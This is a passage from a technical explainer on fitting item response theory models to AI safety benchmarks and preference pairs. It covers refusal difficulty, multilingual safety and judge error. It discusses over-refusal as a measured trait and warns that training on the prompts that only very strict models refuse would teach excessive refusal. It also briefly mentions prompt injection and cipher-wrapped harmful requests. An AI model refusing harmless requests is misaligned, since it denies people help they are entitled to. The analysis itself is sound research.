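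The Rasch model allows a third method that needs no such assumption. Take the models that pass exactly one of prompts $j$ and $k$. The probability that a model in this group passed $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i-b_j}}{e^{\theta_i-b_j}+e^{\theta_i-b_k}} = \sigma(b_k-b_j)$$

The ability cancels, much as the term $Z(x)$ does in DPO. If the lock request has a difficulty of −1.5 and another prompt 0.5, then 88% of the models that refuse only one of them should refuse the lock request, however safe those models are overall. Yang and Ma (2024) use this in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*. They randomly pair up each model's answers, keep the pairs with one pass and one failure, and estimate the difficulties from those pairs alone. The method works even when each model has answered only a few prompts. In the 2PL, the ability cancels only if the two prompts have the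 same discrimination.

### No natural zero or unit

The 2PL scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves every probability unchanged. It has no natural unit either, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations also leaves the probabilities unchanged. For instance, if we double every position on the scale and add 10, the prompt's difficulty moves from 0.5 to 11, and the models at −1, 0 and 2 move to 8, 10 and 14. If we also halve the prompt's discrimination from 1.5 to 0.75, the models still respond safely with probabilities of 0.10, 0.32 and 0.90.

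The Rasch model has a fixed unit, since its discrimination is always 1, but its zero is just as arbitrary.

Analysts usually fix the scale by giving the models' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A prompt with a difficulty of 0.5 is then half a standard deviation above the average ability of the models in the fit. If a developer adds twenty very safe models and refits, the average ability rises and every prompt's estimated difficulty falls, even though the prompts haven't changed. Difficulties from separate fits therefore have to be put on one scale before they can be compared.

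### Few models and many prompts

A safety benchmark may have thousands of prompts but fewer than two hundred models to answer them, whereas an exam board may have thousands of candidates for each question. In a 2PL fit, each new prompt adds two parameters but only one answer from each model, so extra prompts mainly make the ability estimates more precise. Estimating the item parameters more precisely requires more models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the standard errors of the item parameters were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the errors took four times as many models.

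Asking the same model again reduces the noise in each cell but doesn't add a new respondent. Takayama and Shimizu also replaced some of the right-or-wrong answers with the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Starting with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities gave slightly smaller item errors than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu assumed that the probabilities were less noisy, so the size of the benefit depends on how true that is. For harmful requests, which have no single correct answer, a developer could instead sample several answers and use the share that were safe.

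Both requests in the eight-model table would cause problems in a real fit. The lock request perfectly separates the safer half of the models from the rest, so a steeper curve always fits better and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the request's discrimination is infinite.

The plants request has a discrimination close to zero, which makes its difficulty unstable. If its discrimination is 0.1, its difficulty is about −4 when the average model refuses it with probability 0.6, and about +4 when that probability is 0.4. With a discrimination of 1.5, the same change would move the difficulty only from −0.27 to 0.27. Discriminations this low aren't rare. When Takayama and Shimizu applied item response theory to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had a discrimination of exactly zero, so they left those out when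 summarising difficulty.

A prompt that every model passes or every model fails has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty. If all the models refuse it, a difficulty of −5 fits better than −4, and −6 fits better still. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove such prompts before fitting. Before choosing items for shorter tests, Spagliardi and colleagues also remove prompts on which almost all the models agree. This leaves a gap for safety training, because developers may most want to know about the requests that every model complies with.

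Priors keep the other estimates finite by making extreme values improbable in advance. The prior in *CalibratedRubric* puts about 95% of discriminations between 0.38 and 2.7. Spagliardi and colleagues use a wider prior, which puts the same share between about 0.14 and 7.1.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much their priors helped. They split their models into two random halves, found the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured the discrimination of the same prompts in the other. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, those prompts kept 38% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 76% with them. On a similar benchmark, the figures were 28% and 68%. Most of the discrimination estimated for these prompts without priors was therefore due to chance, as was a smaller share of the discrimination estimated with them.

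A simpler alternative is the Rasch model, which estimates only one parameter per prompt. Which model is better depends on how heavily one penalises extra parameters, and the two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, disagreed on most of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted. Prompts very likely do differ in discrimination, but data from fewer than two hundred models may not be enough to estimate those differences well.

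### What the models assume

Both models assume that a single trait explains the answers, but safety may not be one trait. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a language model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The estimated difficulty of an injection prompt would then depend on how many injection-resistant models are in the table.

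Mixing in tests of over-refusal causes a worse problem. Suppose one column is the request from the user locked out of his own house, scored 1 if the model helps. Models that refuse everything would pass the lock request and fail this one. Its discrimination should be negative, but most fits allow only positive values, so the prompt would appear to barely separate models.

A rough way to check whether a single ability score fits a set of questions is to measure how much of the variation in answers one component explains. Takayama and Shimizu found that the first component accounted for 64% of the variance among high school psychology questions in MMLU but only 26% among abstract algebra questions, so a single ability score describes the psychology questions much better.

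The second assumption is independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, its answer to one prompt shouldn't help us predict its answer to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that paraphrased and duplicate items often violate this, even for models with no memory of earlier questions. If a benchmark contains the lock request in five wordings and every model answers all five the same way, the fit counts one piece of evidence five times. For the prompt with a discrimination of 1.5, the standard error of a model's ability at the peak would appear to be 0.60 instead of 1.33.

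Researchers can find pairs of prompts that share something besides the trait by subtracting the fitted probability from each answer and correlating the remainders between prompts. This correlation is called Q3, and a strong one means the two prompts share something else. Chance also produces some correlation, so *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) simulates data in which answers are independent given the trait and flags only the pairs of items whose Q3 exceeds 95% of the simulated values.

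The models in the table should also be independent of one another, but they often aren't. Developers fine-tune many versions of the same base model and distil large models into small ones by training the small model on the large one's answers. Paquin and Jain's table of 1,000 models contained 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of base family and size. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, models derived from Mistral formed a separate branch in a plot of ability against average score. If a table of 100 models holds ten originals and nine near-copies of each, the true standard error of a difficulty estimate is about three times the calculated one.

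Including related models can make difficulty estimates look more repeatable than they are. Paquin and Jain randomly split 500 models into two halves and estimated the difficulties separately from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts versions of the same model in both halves, so this is strong evidence that the estimates are stable for that mix of models and weaker evidence for other mixes.

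Finally, the 2PL assumes that the probability of a safe response rises with ability. A harmful request written in a cipher might violate this assumption. The least safe models may also be the least capable, and if they can't decode the request, they produce nonsense that a judge marks as safe. Models with somewhat higher ability would decode it and comply, and those with the highest ability would decode it and refuse. The true probability of a safe response would then fall before rising, but the 2PL can fit only a rising curve, so the fit would probably give a low discrimination and an unreliable difficulty.

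### From difficulty to reward margin

IRT difficulty and the reward margin look like unrelated measures, but they share the same mathematics. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that the chosen answer wins are the reward margin:

$$\log\frac{P(y_c \succ y_r)}{P(y_r \succ y_c)} = r_c - r_r = m$$

The Rasch model gives the log-odds of passing as a difference as well:

$$\log\frac{P(x_{ij}=1)}{P(x_{ij}=0)} = \theta_i - b_j$$

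Yang and Ma describe the Rasch model as a special case of Bradley-Terry in which every contest is between a respondent and an item. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) also draws the connection in reverse, treating a contest between two players as a test that one of them takes, with the opponent's strength as its difficulty.

To connect the two for safety pairs, let the columns of the table be preference pairs instead of prompts. A model passes a pair if it ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Let $m_{ij}$ be model $i$'s margin on pair $j$, so that the model passes with probability $\sigma(m_{ij})$. If the Rasch model is exactly right, both equations describe the same log-odds and $m_{ij} = \theta_i - b_j$. In real data something is left over:

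$$m_{ij} = \theta_i - b_j + e_{ij}$$

We can set the average ability to 0 and let the leftovers $e_{ij}$ average 0 for every pair and every model. Averaging the margins over $N$ models then gives

$$b_j = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{ij}$$

A pair's Rasch difficulty is its average margin across models, with the sign reversed. This average is the part of the margin that all the models share. The rest is specific to each model and consists of the ability $\theta_i$, which raises or lowers model $i$'s margins on every pair, and $e_{ij}$, which affects only its margin on pair $j$.

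Here are invented margins for three models on three pairs:

| | Lock | Plants | Locked out | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1 |
| Difficulty | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | |

Using only the abilities and difficulties, we would predict a margin of −0.5 for model 3 on the plants pair and −1.5 on the locked-out pair. Its actual margins are both −1.0, so the two pairs are equally hard for model 3 even though their Rasch difficulties differ by one unit. Someone about to train model 3 would do better to use its own margins, but difficulty is the better guess for a model whose margins nobody has measured.

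Gao and colleagues do something similar when they average each pair's validation loss over three training runs. But their scoring models are all copies of one starting model, so the average reduces the noise of individual runs and keeps any error peculiar to that model. Averaging over different models would remove more error, but not the errors that all the models share. For example, if every scoring model's margins shrink when the rejected answer is long, the pair's estimated difficulty will partly reflect that length.

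The averages exactly match a fitted Rasch difficulty only when there are no residuals. An ordinary IRT fit uses only passes and failures, so it ignores whether a model ranked a pair correctly by a margin of 0.1 or 10. The scoring models should use the same $\beta$, or those with higher values could dominate the average.

In the 2PL, the average margin is $-a_j b_j$, so it no longer depends on difficulty $b_j$ alone but also on discrimination $a_j$. A pair with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0.5 has an average margin of −0.75. A pair with discrimination 0.3 and difficulty 2.5 has the same average margin, but would look far harder in a ranking by $b_j$.

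The derivation also applies only when the table records how models rank two given answers. If the table records refusals instead, ability minus difficulty is the log-odds that a model refuses. A pair's margin doesn't determine those log-odds, as the failed DPO runs in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* showed.

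## What has item response theory shown about harmful requests?

Most researchers who have fitted item response models to harmful requests did so to shorten a benchmark or find out what it measures. They had to estimate every prompt's difficulty, so their results also show how much we can trust those estimates.

### Eight benchmarks, at least two traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who are independent researchers and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter logistic (2PL) model to each benchmark, covering 5,067 prompts in total.

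The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model was preferred to the Rasch model, which assumes that all items have equal discrimination, because likelihood-ratio tests rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks. Fitted discriminations differed about tenfold within every benchmark, though a split-half check showed that some of that spread was noise. The check did not cover difficulty.

Each model now had eight ability scores, one per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the 134 models with complete data and used factor analysis to see how many underlying traits would account for the differences between them. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

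| Benchmark | Prompts | Tests | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | refusal of harmful requests | LLM judge | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | refusal of harmful requests | fine-tuned LLM | refusal strictness |
| AHB | 676 | refusal of harmful requests | LLM judge | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | over-refusal | LLM judge | refusal strictness, reversed |
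| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | refusal of harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | truthful answers | text-similarity score | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | 520 | refusal of harmful requests | string matching | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | contextual harm in health questions | string matching | contextual harm |

Oddly, Do-Not-Answer, which consists of requests that a model should refuse, is grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench's blunt requests are grouped with health questions. The scoring method may partly explain how the factors separate. According to the scorer column, language models scored all four benchmarks in the first group, and string matching scored both benchmarks in the last. Rescoring AdvBench with an LLM judge would be a simple way to test this.

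The number of traits is also uncertain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all the prompts together, BIC was lowest with two traits, but they treat only "at least two" as firm. Even with two, difficulties can't be compared between benchmarks, because a difficulty of 1 on HarmBench and a difficulty of 1 on TruthfulQA are positions on nearly unrelated scales.

Even a single benchmark may mix traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts. About half of the prompts are direct harmful requests, a quarter are harmful requests set inside a longer scenario, and a quarter are requests for copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and used log-loss (lower is better) to measure how well each predicted the hidden answers. A 2PL scored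 0.470 with one trait and 0.258 with a separate trait for each kind of prompt.

However, a one-trait 3PL, which adds only a floor to each prompt's curve, scored 0.322, so about 70% of the improvement did not require a second trait. The copyright prompts may account for much of the rest, since a model can refuse requests about weapons while complying with requests for song lyrics. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench prompts, about as many as remain when the copyright prompts are removed, and their HarmBench abilities correlated at 0.89 with those from SORRY-Bench. A single scale looks more defensible for direct harmful requests than for the full range of behavior that safety benchmarks test.

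### When almost every model refuses

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the 2PL to six benchmarks and compared how much discrimination varies within each, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A high value means that a few prompts account for most of a benchmark's ability to separate models. The coefficient ranged from 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests, to 0.97 for WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, with HarmBench at 0.61. But WMDP-Bio and SafetyBench, which had the next highest value (0.93), each had answers from only 29 models, so chance probably accounts for part of the spread in both.

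A ceiling effect is the more serious problem. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the prompts. Stewart and colleagues found the same effect in three of the four refusal datasets they used, which had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94.

Spagliardi and colleagues point out that IRT still separates models whose safety scores are near the maximum. The 67 models' abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could be almost five units apart. With 1,000 prompts, though, a score of 0.999 means one unsafe answer. If all the prompts were equally hard, a second unsafe answer would lower that model's ability by 0.69 in a Rasch fit without priors. For a model with 43 unsafe answers, one more would lower it by only 0.02. The ability estimates of the safest models therefore depend on one or two answers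 each.

Because of the ceiling, a few weak models mostly determine the prompts' difficulty estimates. Suppose a prompt has a discrimination of 1.5, ten models have abilities equal to its difficulty, and the other 67 are four units above it. Each of the ten contributes about 0.56 to the Fisher information on the prompt's difficulty and each of the 67 about 0.006, so the ten weak models supply 94% of the information.

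If six of those ten models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, the difficulty ranking largely reflects which prompts that base model will comply with. A developer whose model already refuses 98% of the prompts would learn little from the ranking about the other 2%. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating item parameters as intrinsic properties of the prompts, because the parameters depend on which models are included in the fit.

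The parameters carry some information about models that weren't used to fit them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 2PL to three-quarters of their models, then used it to pick about ten prompts for each remaining model, choosing each one based on the model's previous answers. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, those prompts predicted the model's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random prompts did. Spagliardi and colleagues ran a similar test on HarmBench, but measured how well the chosen prompts reproduced the ranking of models, and found that random prompts did just as well. Neither test isolates the effect of difficulty, because the selection also favours prompts with high discrimination.

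### When refusing everything scores highest

On a benchmark of harmful requests, a model that refuses every message gets a perfect score. Without priors, its estimated ability would be infinite. On WMDP-Bio, a correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model with no knowledge of biology appears very safe.

"Ability" on these scales is therefore more a disposition than a skill, and "refusal strictness" is a better name for it. The over-refusal results support this reading. On OR-Bench-Hard, a model scores 1 for answering a harmless request that sounds harmful, and abilities there had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. This is closer to the strong link between safety and over-refusal that *Blind Refusal* cites than to the near-zero correlation that Al Hasan and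 Biswas found.

If ability is strictness, a prompt's difficulty is how strict a model must be to refuse it. Difficulty then doesn't measure how dangerous the request is, or how much understanding it takes to recognize the danger. The plants request, from the user whose neighbour forgot to leave a key, would get a high difficulty because only very strict models refuse it. A developer who selected the hardest prompts for extra refusal training would include it, and the model would learn to over-refuse.

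One of the 315 prompts in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to rate the wording of the English prompts. It rated 45 of them as mostly harmless or open to a harmless reading.

Pairing each harmful request with a harmless lookalike would help show whether a model distinguishes between them. If a model refuses the lock request but helps a user who is locked out of his own house, it must be distinguishing between the two, because strictness alone would lead it to treat both the same way.

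### A band instead of a rising curve

In the 2PL, more ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is wrong for propensities, which are tendencies such as risk aversion, where both too much and too little can make a model fail. They give each item $j$ a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

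$$P(x_{ij}=1) = A_j\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - l_j)\big)\,\sigma\big(a_j(u_j - \theta_i)\big)$$

Success is likely only when the model's propensity $\theta_i$ lies between the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve is always 1, which leaves the ordinary 2PL. If the lower limit goes to minus infinity, only the falling curve remains.

Without a correction, a narrow band would have a low peak, which would wrongly imply that nobody can do well on the item. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fix this in two steps. With $r_j$ as half the width of the band, they replace the slope $a_j$ with a steeper one for narrow bands, and then scale the curve so that it peaks at 1:

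$$a_j' = a_j + e^{1/r_j} - 1 \qquad A_j = \frac{1}{\sigma(a_j' r_j)^2}$$

The probability at either limit then stays close to one half, which keeps the usual meaning of difficulty.

Refusal strictness would suit this model if we scored each answer as right or wrong for its request, instead of as a refusal or not. The lock request has only a lower limit, because no model is too strict for it, while the locked-out request has only an upper limit. The plants request may have both, if the right answer is to suggest ringing the neighbour. A lax model would explain how to pick the lock, and an overly strict one would refuse to discuss it. With limits of −1 and 1 and a slope of 1, the probability of a correct answer is 1 for a model at 0, 0.57 for a model at either limit, and 0.07 for a model at −2 or 2.

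Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have GPT-4.1 rate each item's limits on a scale from −3 to 3, following a written rubric, instead of estimating them from a table of models' answers. Adding twenty very safe models to a study would therefore not change any item's limits, but the limits are only as good as GPT-4.1's judgment.

They tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They instructed twelve language models to show each propensity at seven levels and then estimated the level from the answers. For most combinations of model and propensity, the instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or higher, but for introversion in one model the correlation was only 0.12. The ratings also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. They predicted results on each of six existing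 benchmarks with a classifier trained on the other five. Adding propensities to ratings of the abilities a question needs raised the AUROC by 0.019.

None of the four propensities was refusal. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the list to 28 but also omits refusal. In its test of the annotation step, a language model wrote items to fit chosen limits, and GPT-5.1 rated them without seeing those limits. GPT-5.1's ratings matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of the items and came within one level of both on 83.2%. Every intended band reached one end of the scale, so the test didn't cover the two-sided items that the psychometric model was designed for.

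The band model would also need to tolerate more noise before it could be used on safety data. Its probability of success is exactly 1 at the middle of the band, so a single judging error there would rule out a propensity value that might otherwise fit perfectly. If a dataset contains only safety pairs, where the safe answer is always some kind of refusal, there may be no upper limits to estimate. The band becomes useful when the same scale also includes borderline and harmless requests.

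### The same request in ten languages

A translated prompt can be harder than the original because models are weaker in that language generally, or because something about that particular prompt changes in translation. Zhang and colleagues built a model to separate these effects. They collected ten answers to each MultiJail prompt in ten languages from 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million answers in total. In their model, the probability that configuration $i$ responds safely to prompt $j$ in language $L$ is

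$$P(x_{ijL}=1) = \sigma\Big(a_j\big[(\theta_i + \delta_{iL}) - (b_j + \gamma_L + \tau_{jL})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the configuration's ability in English, $\delta_{iL}$ is how much that ability changes in language $L$, $b_j$ is the prompt's own difficulty, and $\gamma_L$ is the language's general effect. The term $\tau_{jL}$ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, a form of differential item functioning. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

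Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and a prompt has a difficulty of −0.5 and a discrimination of 2. The model refuses the English version of the prompt with probability 0.95. In another language, the model's ability is 0.3 lower and the language effect is −0.1, which lowers the probability to 0.93. If the prompt also has a $\tau$ of 1.5 in that language, the probability falls to 0.40. A raw refusal rate would show the drop from 95% to 40%, but not that nearly all of it comes from the translation of this one prompt.

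The data alone can't separate $\gamma_L$ from $\tau_{jL}$, because raising $\gamma_L$ by 1 and lowering every $\tau$ in that language by 1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages, and held their $\tau$ values close to zero. For the other prompts, a prior pulls $\tau$ towards zero unless the answers give clear evidence of a shift. In simulations resembling the real data, with half of the prompts shifting between languages, 27% of the chosen anchors were prompts that shifted. When all the shifts went in the same direction, 60% of the anchors were prompts that shifted, which is worse than choosing anchors at random.

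Most of the prompts were easier outside English. Of the 275 non-anchor prompts, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English, 34% were harder in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% were harder in each of the other seven languages. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Correcting for answers that showed a failure to understand the language changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, so incomprehension doesn't explain this.

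Adding the prompt-specific term $\tau$ raised the model's AUROC on held-out answers from 0.887 to 0.939. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in $\tau$, so a single adjustment for each language would miss most of it. Item difficulty also varies by language outside safety. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* finds that between 34% and 63% of the tested school mathematics problems differ significantly in difficulty from their English versions, depending on the language.

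Some of the largest values of $\tau$ come from translation errors in the dataset. The five highest all belong to one prompt, which asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. The Bengali version asks how to warm a car. Only 43% of answers to the Bengali version counted as safe, presumably because many models answered the harmless question they had received. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but among the 50 most extreme values that native speakers had checked, bad translations were about three times as common as chance would predict.

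The choice of English as the baseline also affects $\tau$. If models refuse a prompt unusually readily in English, its $\tau$ will be high in every other language. When Zhang and colleagues refit the model with other reference languages, about 55 of the 100 largest values remained among the 100 largest on average, judging by the overlap they report. When they split the data in half, the estimates of the prompts' own difficulties from the two halves had a correlation of 0.985. But the 61 configurations are 16 models at various sampling settings, so this mainly shows that the estimates are repeatable for those 16 models.

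Zhang and colleagues also conclude that refusal in MultiJail is close to a single trait. The largest factor in their data was 7.4 times as strong as the next. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, it was only 3.3 times as strong, barely above their threshold of 3. The MultiJail result doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on the eight benchmarks, because MultiJail has no tests of over-refusal or truthfulness and a single judge scored all of it.

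### Judge errors and single answers

An IRT fit treats each 0 or 1 in the table as correct, but a judge usually assigns these scores and can make mistakes. When GPT-5.2, the judge for the multilingual study, rated 300 answers as safe or unsafe, it agreed with one human evaluator on 93.2% of them and with another on 96.6%. Errors matter most where failures are rare. If all 77 models refuse a prompt and the judge wrongly marks 3% of refusals as unsafe, the table will show two or three failures on average. These errors can affect strong models as easily as weak ones, so the prompt will look both harder and less discriminating than it is.

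Apparent difficulty depends on which model judges the answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the unsafe rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok configuration and from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Judges also disagreed nearly twice as often on the prompts with the 100 largest values of $\tau$ as on the rest (17.7% against 9.8%), so an extreme difficulty estimate is a good reason to read the answers.

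A lenient judge makes prompts look easier. Suppose a prompt has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5, and the judge passes 30% of unsafe answers. A model with an ability of −0.11 will then appear to respond safely half of the time, so a 2PL would probably put the difficulty about 0.6 too low. A 3PL could account for the error with its floor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the 3PL improved AIC only on HarmBench, and they suggest judge leniency as the cause. Stewart and colleagues also found that a floor helped on HarmBench, but they counted an answer as safe only if two judges both gave it a perfect score, so leniency is a less likely explanation there. The floor may instead be compensating for a trait missing from the model.

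The threshold for "safe" matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also counted answers as safe if they refuse the harmful part and give only general information. Some of these could fail under the stricter rule, including the kind of helpful but safe answer that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give. A prompt that invites such answers would then look hard because of the scoring rule.

Most of these tables also record only one answer per model and prompt. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues where one trait determined everything, the largest component explained only 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, but 73% with ten. So a table of single answers can make one trait look like several. This problem affects the factor analysis of the eight benchmarks less, because each ability score averages over hundreds of prompts.

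Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in sampling but doesn't remove all variation. When they collected answers again from the same models, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 25% of TruthfulQA questions, where a slightly different wording can push the similarity score across the threshold. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the difficulty describes. A model that complies with the lock request in three of every ten sampled answers may well refuse at temperature zero, and would then get the same 1 in the table as a model that never complies.

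## How can item response theory be applied to training pairs?

Item response theory (IRT) needs many respondents for every item. Safety benchmarks have them because researchers run the same prompts on many models. A training set may hold tens of thousands of pairs, but a developer normally uses it on a single model. People can't easily supply the missing responses. Lalor and colleagues point out that IRT studies usually have hundreds or thousands of people answer at most about 100 questions each. SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset from the data-map experiments, has about 550,000 training examples.

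### A crowd of a thousand small models

In 2019, Lalor and colleagues replaced the people with an artificial crowd of deliberately varied models. They trained 1,000 small neural networks on SNLI and another 1,000 on snippets of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each network trained on a random sample of the data with some wrong labels. The sample size and the share of wrong labels varied, so some networks became good at the task and others stayed poor. The networks then answered the items, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the graded answers.

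They also had labels from 1,000 online workers for a sample of items from each dataset. The rank correlation between machine and human difficulty was 0.41 for SNLI and 0.33 for the film reviews. With a crowd of more complex networks, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.39. When they split the workers in half and fitted the model to each half separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99, so noise in the human answers doesn't explain the gap between machine and human difficulty.

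Networks and people sometimes disagree sharply about which items are hard. For example, the pair "Two dogs playing in snow" and "A cat sleeps on floor" is labeled "contradiction". It was the easiest item in the sample for the simpler networks but one of the hardest for people, many of whom answered "neutral". Both sentences can be true, since a cat can sleep indoors while two dogs play outside. The networks had probably learned that a change of animal usually means a contradiction.

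For choosing training data, difficulty for models may matter more than difficulty for people. Lalor and colleagues used the machine difficulties to select SNLI examples for a stronger model called MT-DNN. Its accuracy was:

| Examples selected | 0.1% of the data | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.8 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| Closest to average difficulty | 82.4 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| Easiest | 81.6 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
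| Hardest | 43.7 | 41.6 | 39.9 |

Training on examples of average difficulty worked slightly better than training on random ones in small samples, but worse in the largest. Training on the hardest examples worked very badly, even with about 55,000 of them. Snijders and colleagues got a similar result on SNLI using data maps, and found many bad labels among the hardest examples. The selection here also ignored the balance between the three labels, which could have made the results worse.

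In a separate experiment, selecting examples by the share of networks that answered them correctly gave nearly the same results as selecting by IRT difficulty, as we would expect from a Rasch model fitted to a complete table.

### Matching the data to the model's ability

IRT offers something that a simple count doesn't, because it puts the model's ability and the examples' difficulty on the same scale. Lalor and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, used this to build a curriculum that adapts to the model. An artificial crowd first supplies a difficulty $b_i$ for every training example. Before each epoch, the model in training answers 1,000 examples without updating its weights, and its ability is the value that makes those answers most probable:

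$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \prod_{i} P(z_i \mid \theta, b_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the answer to example $i$ was correct and 0 otherwise. The model then trains for one epoch on every example with $b_i \le \hat\theta$, the examples it should get right at least half the time. If its estimated ability is 0.5, it trains on an example with a difficulty of 0.4 but not yet on one with a difficulty of 0.6. The training set grows as the model improves and shrinks if the model gets worse.

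They tested the method on six language tasks. With a small network trained from scratch, it gave the best accuracy on five tasks and beat ordinary training on all six by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. With BERT, which is pretrained, it was best on only two. Some of the BERT comparisons are hard to interpret because ordinary training gave erratic results. On one task, its accuracy averaged 72.8%, with a confidence interval of ±13 points, so at least one of the five runs probably failed.

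Lalor and Yu also compared IRT difficulty with sentence length, a common proxy for difficulty, using a schedule that added harder examples at a set pace. In the small network, IRT difficulty did better on all six tasks, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two measures were only weakly correlated (−0.19 to 0.21).

One weakness of the method is that each network in the crowd answered every example, including those it had trained on, sometimes with a wrong label. Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fixed this in a successor method, described in *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning*. They fine-tuned ten kinds of pretrained model, including BERT, T5 and GPT-2, on the validation set for one, three or five epochs, then had them answer the training set, which they hadn't trained on. If the estimated ability of the model being trained doesn't rise for two epochs, the new method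 also adds 0.1 to the estimate to let in slightly harder examples.

With DeBERTaV3, another pretrained model, the average results on the same six tasks were:

| Difficulty measure | Schedule | Accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all the data in every epoch | 90.03 | 179 |
| IRT | fixed pace | 90.07 | 154 |
| Sentence length | estimated ability | 87.85 | 107 |
| IRT | estimated ability | 90.95 | 97 |

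IRT difficulty with a fixed schedule was no more accurate than ordinary training. The gain of 0.9 points came only when Meng and colleagues combined it with the ability estimate. Sentence length did badly with the ability-based schedule, but it was at a disadvantage because lengths aren't on the same scale as abilities. The training times leave out building the crowd, which Meng and colleagues treat as a one-off task because the difficulties can be reused.

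A developer would have to change two parts of this method before using it on safety pairs. The first ability estimate would have to come from something other than the model's implicit reward margins, such as its sampled answers, because those margins are all zero before DPO begins. The selection rule would also have to change. If ability means readiness to refuse, the rule holds back exactly the requests the model usually complies with, so a model that complies with nearly everything would start with almost no data.

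Newer curricula often use other scores. Pang and colleagues chose the gap between a judge's ratings partly because the ratings come with the dataset and need no further computation. *LLM Complexity* (2026) samples training examples from easy to hard using its own complexity score, and reports better average accuracy than when answer length or running time is used as the score.

### Training on one level of difficulty

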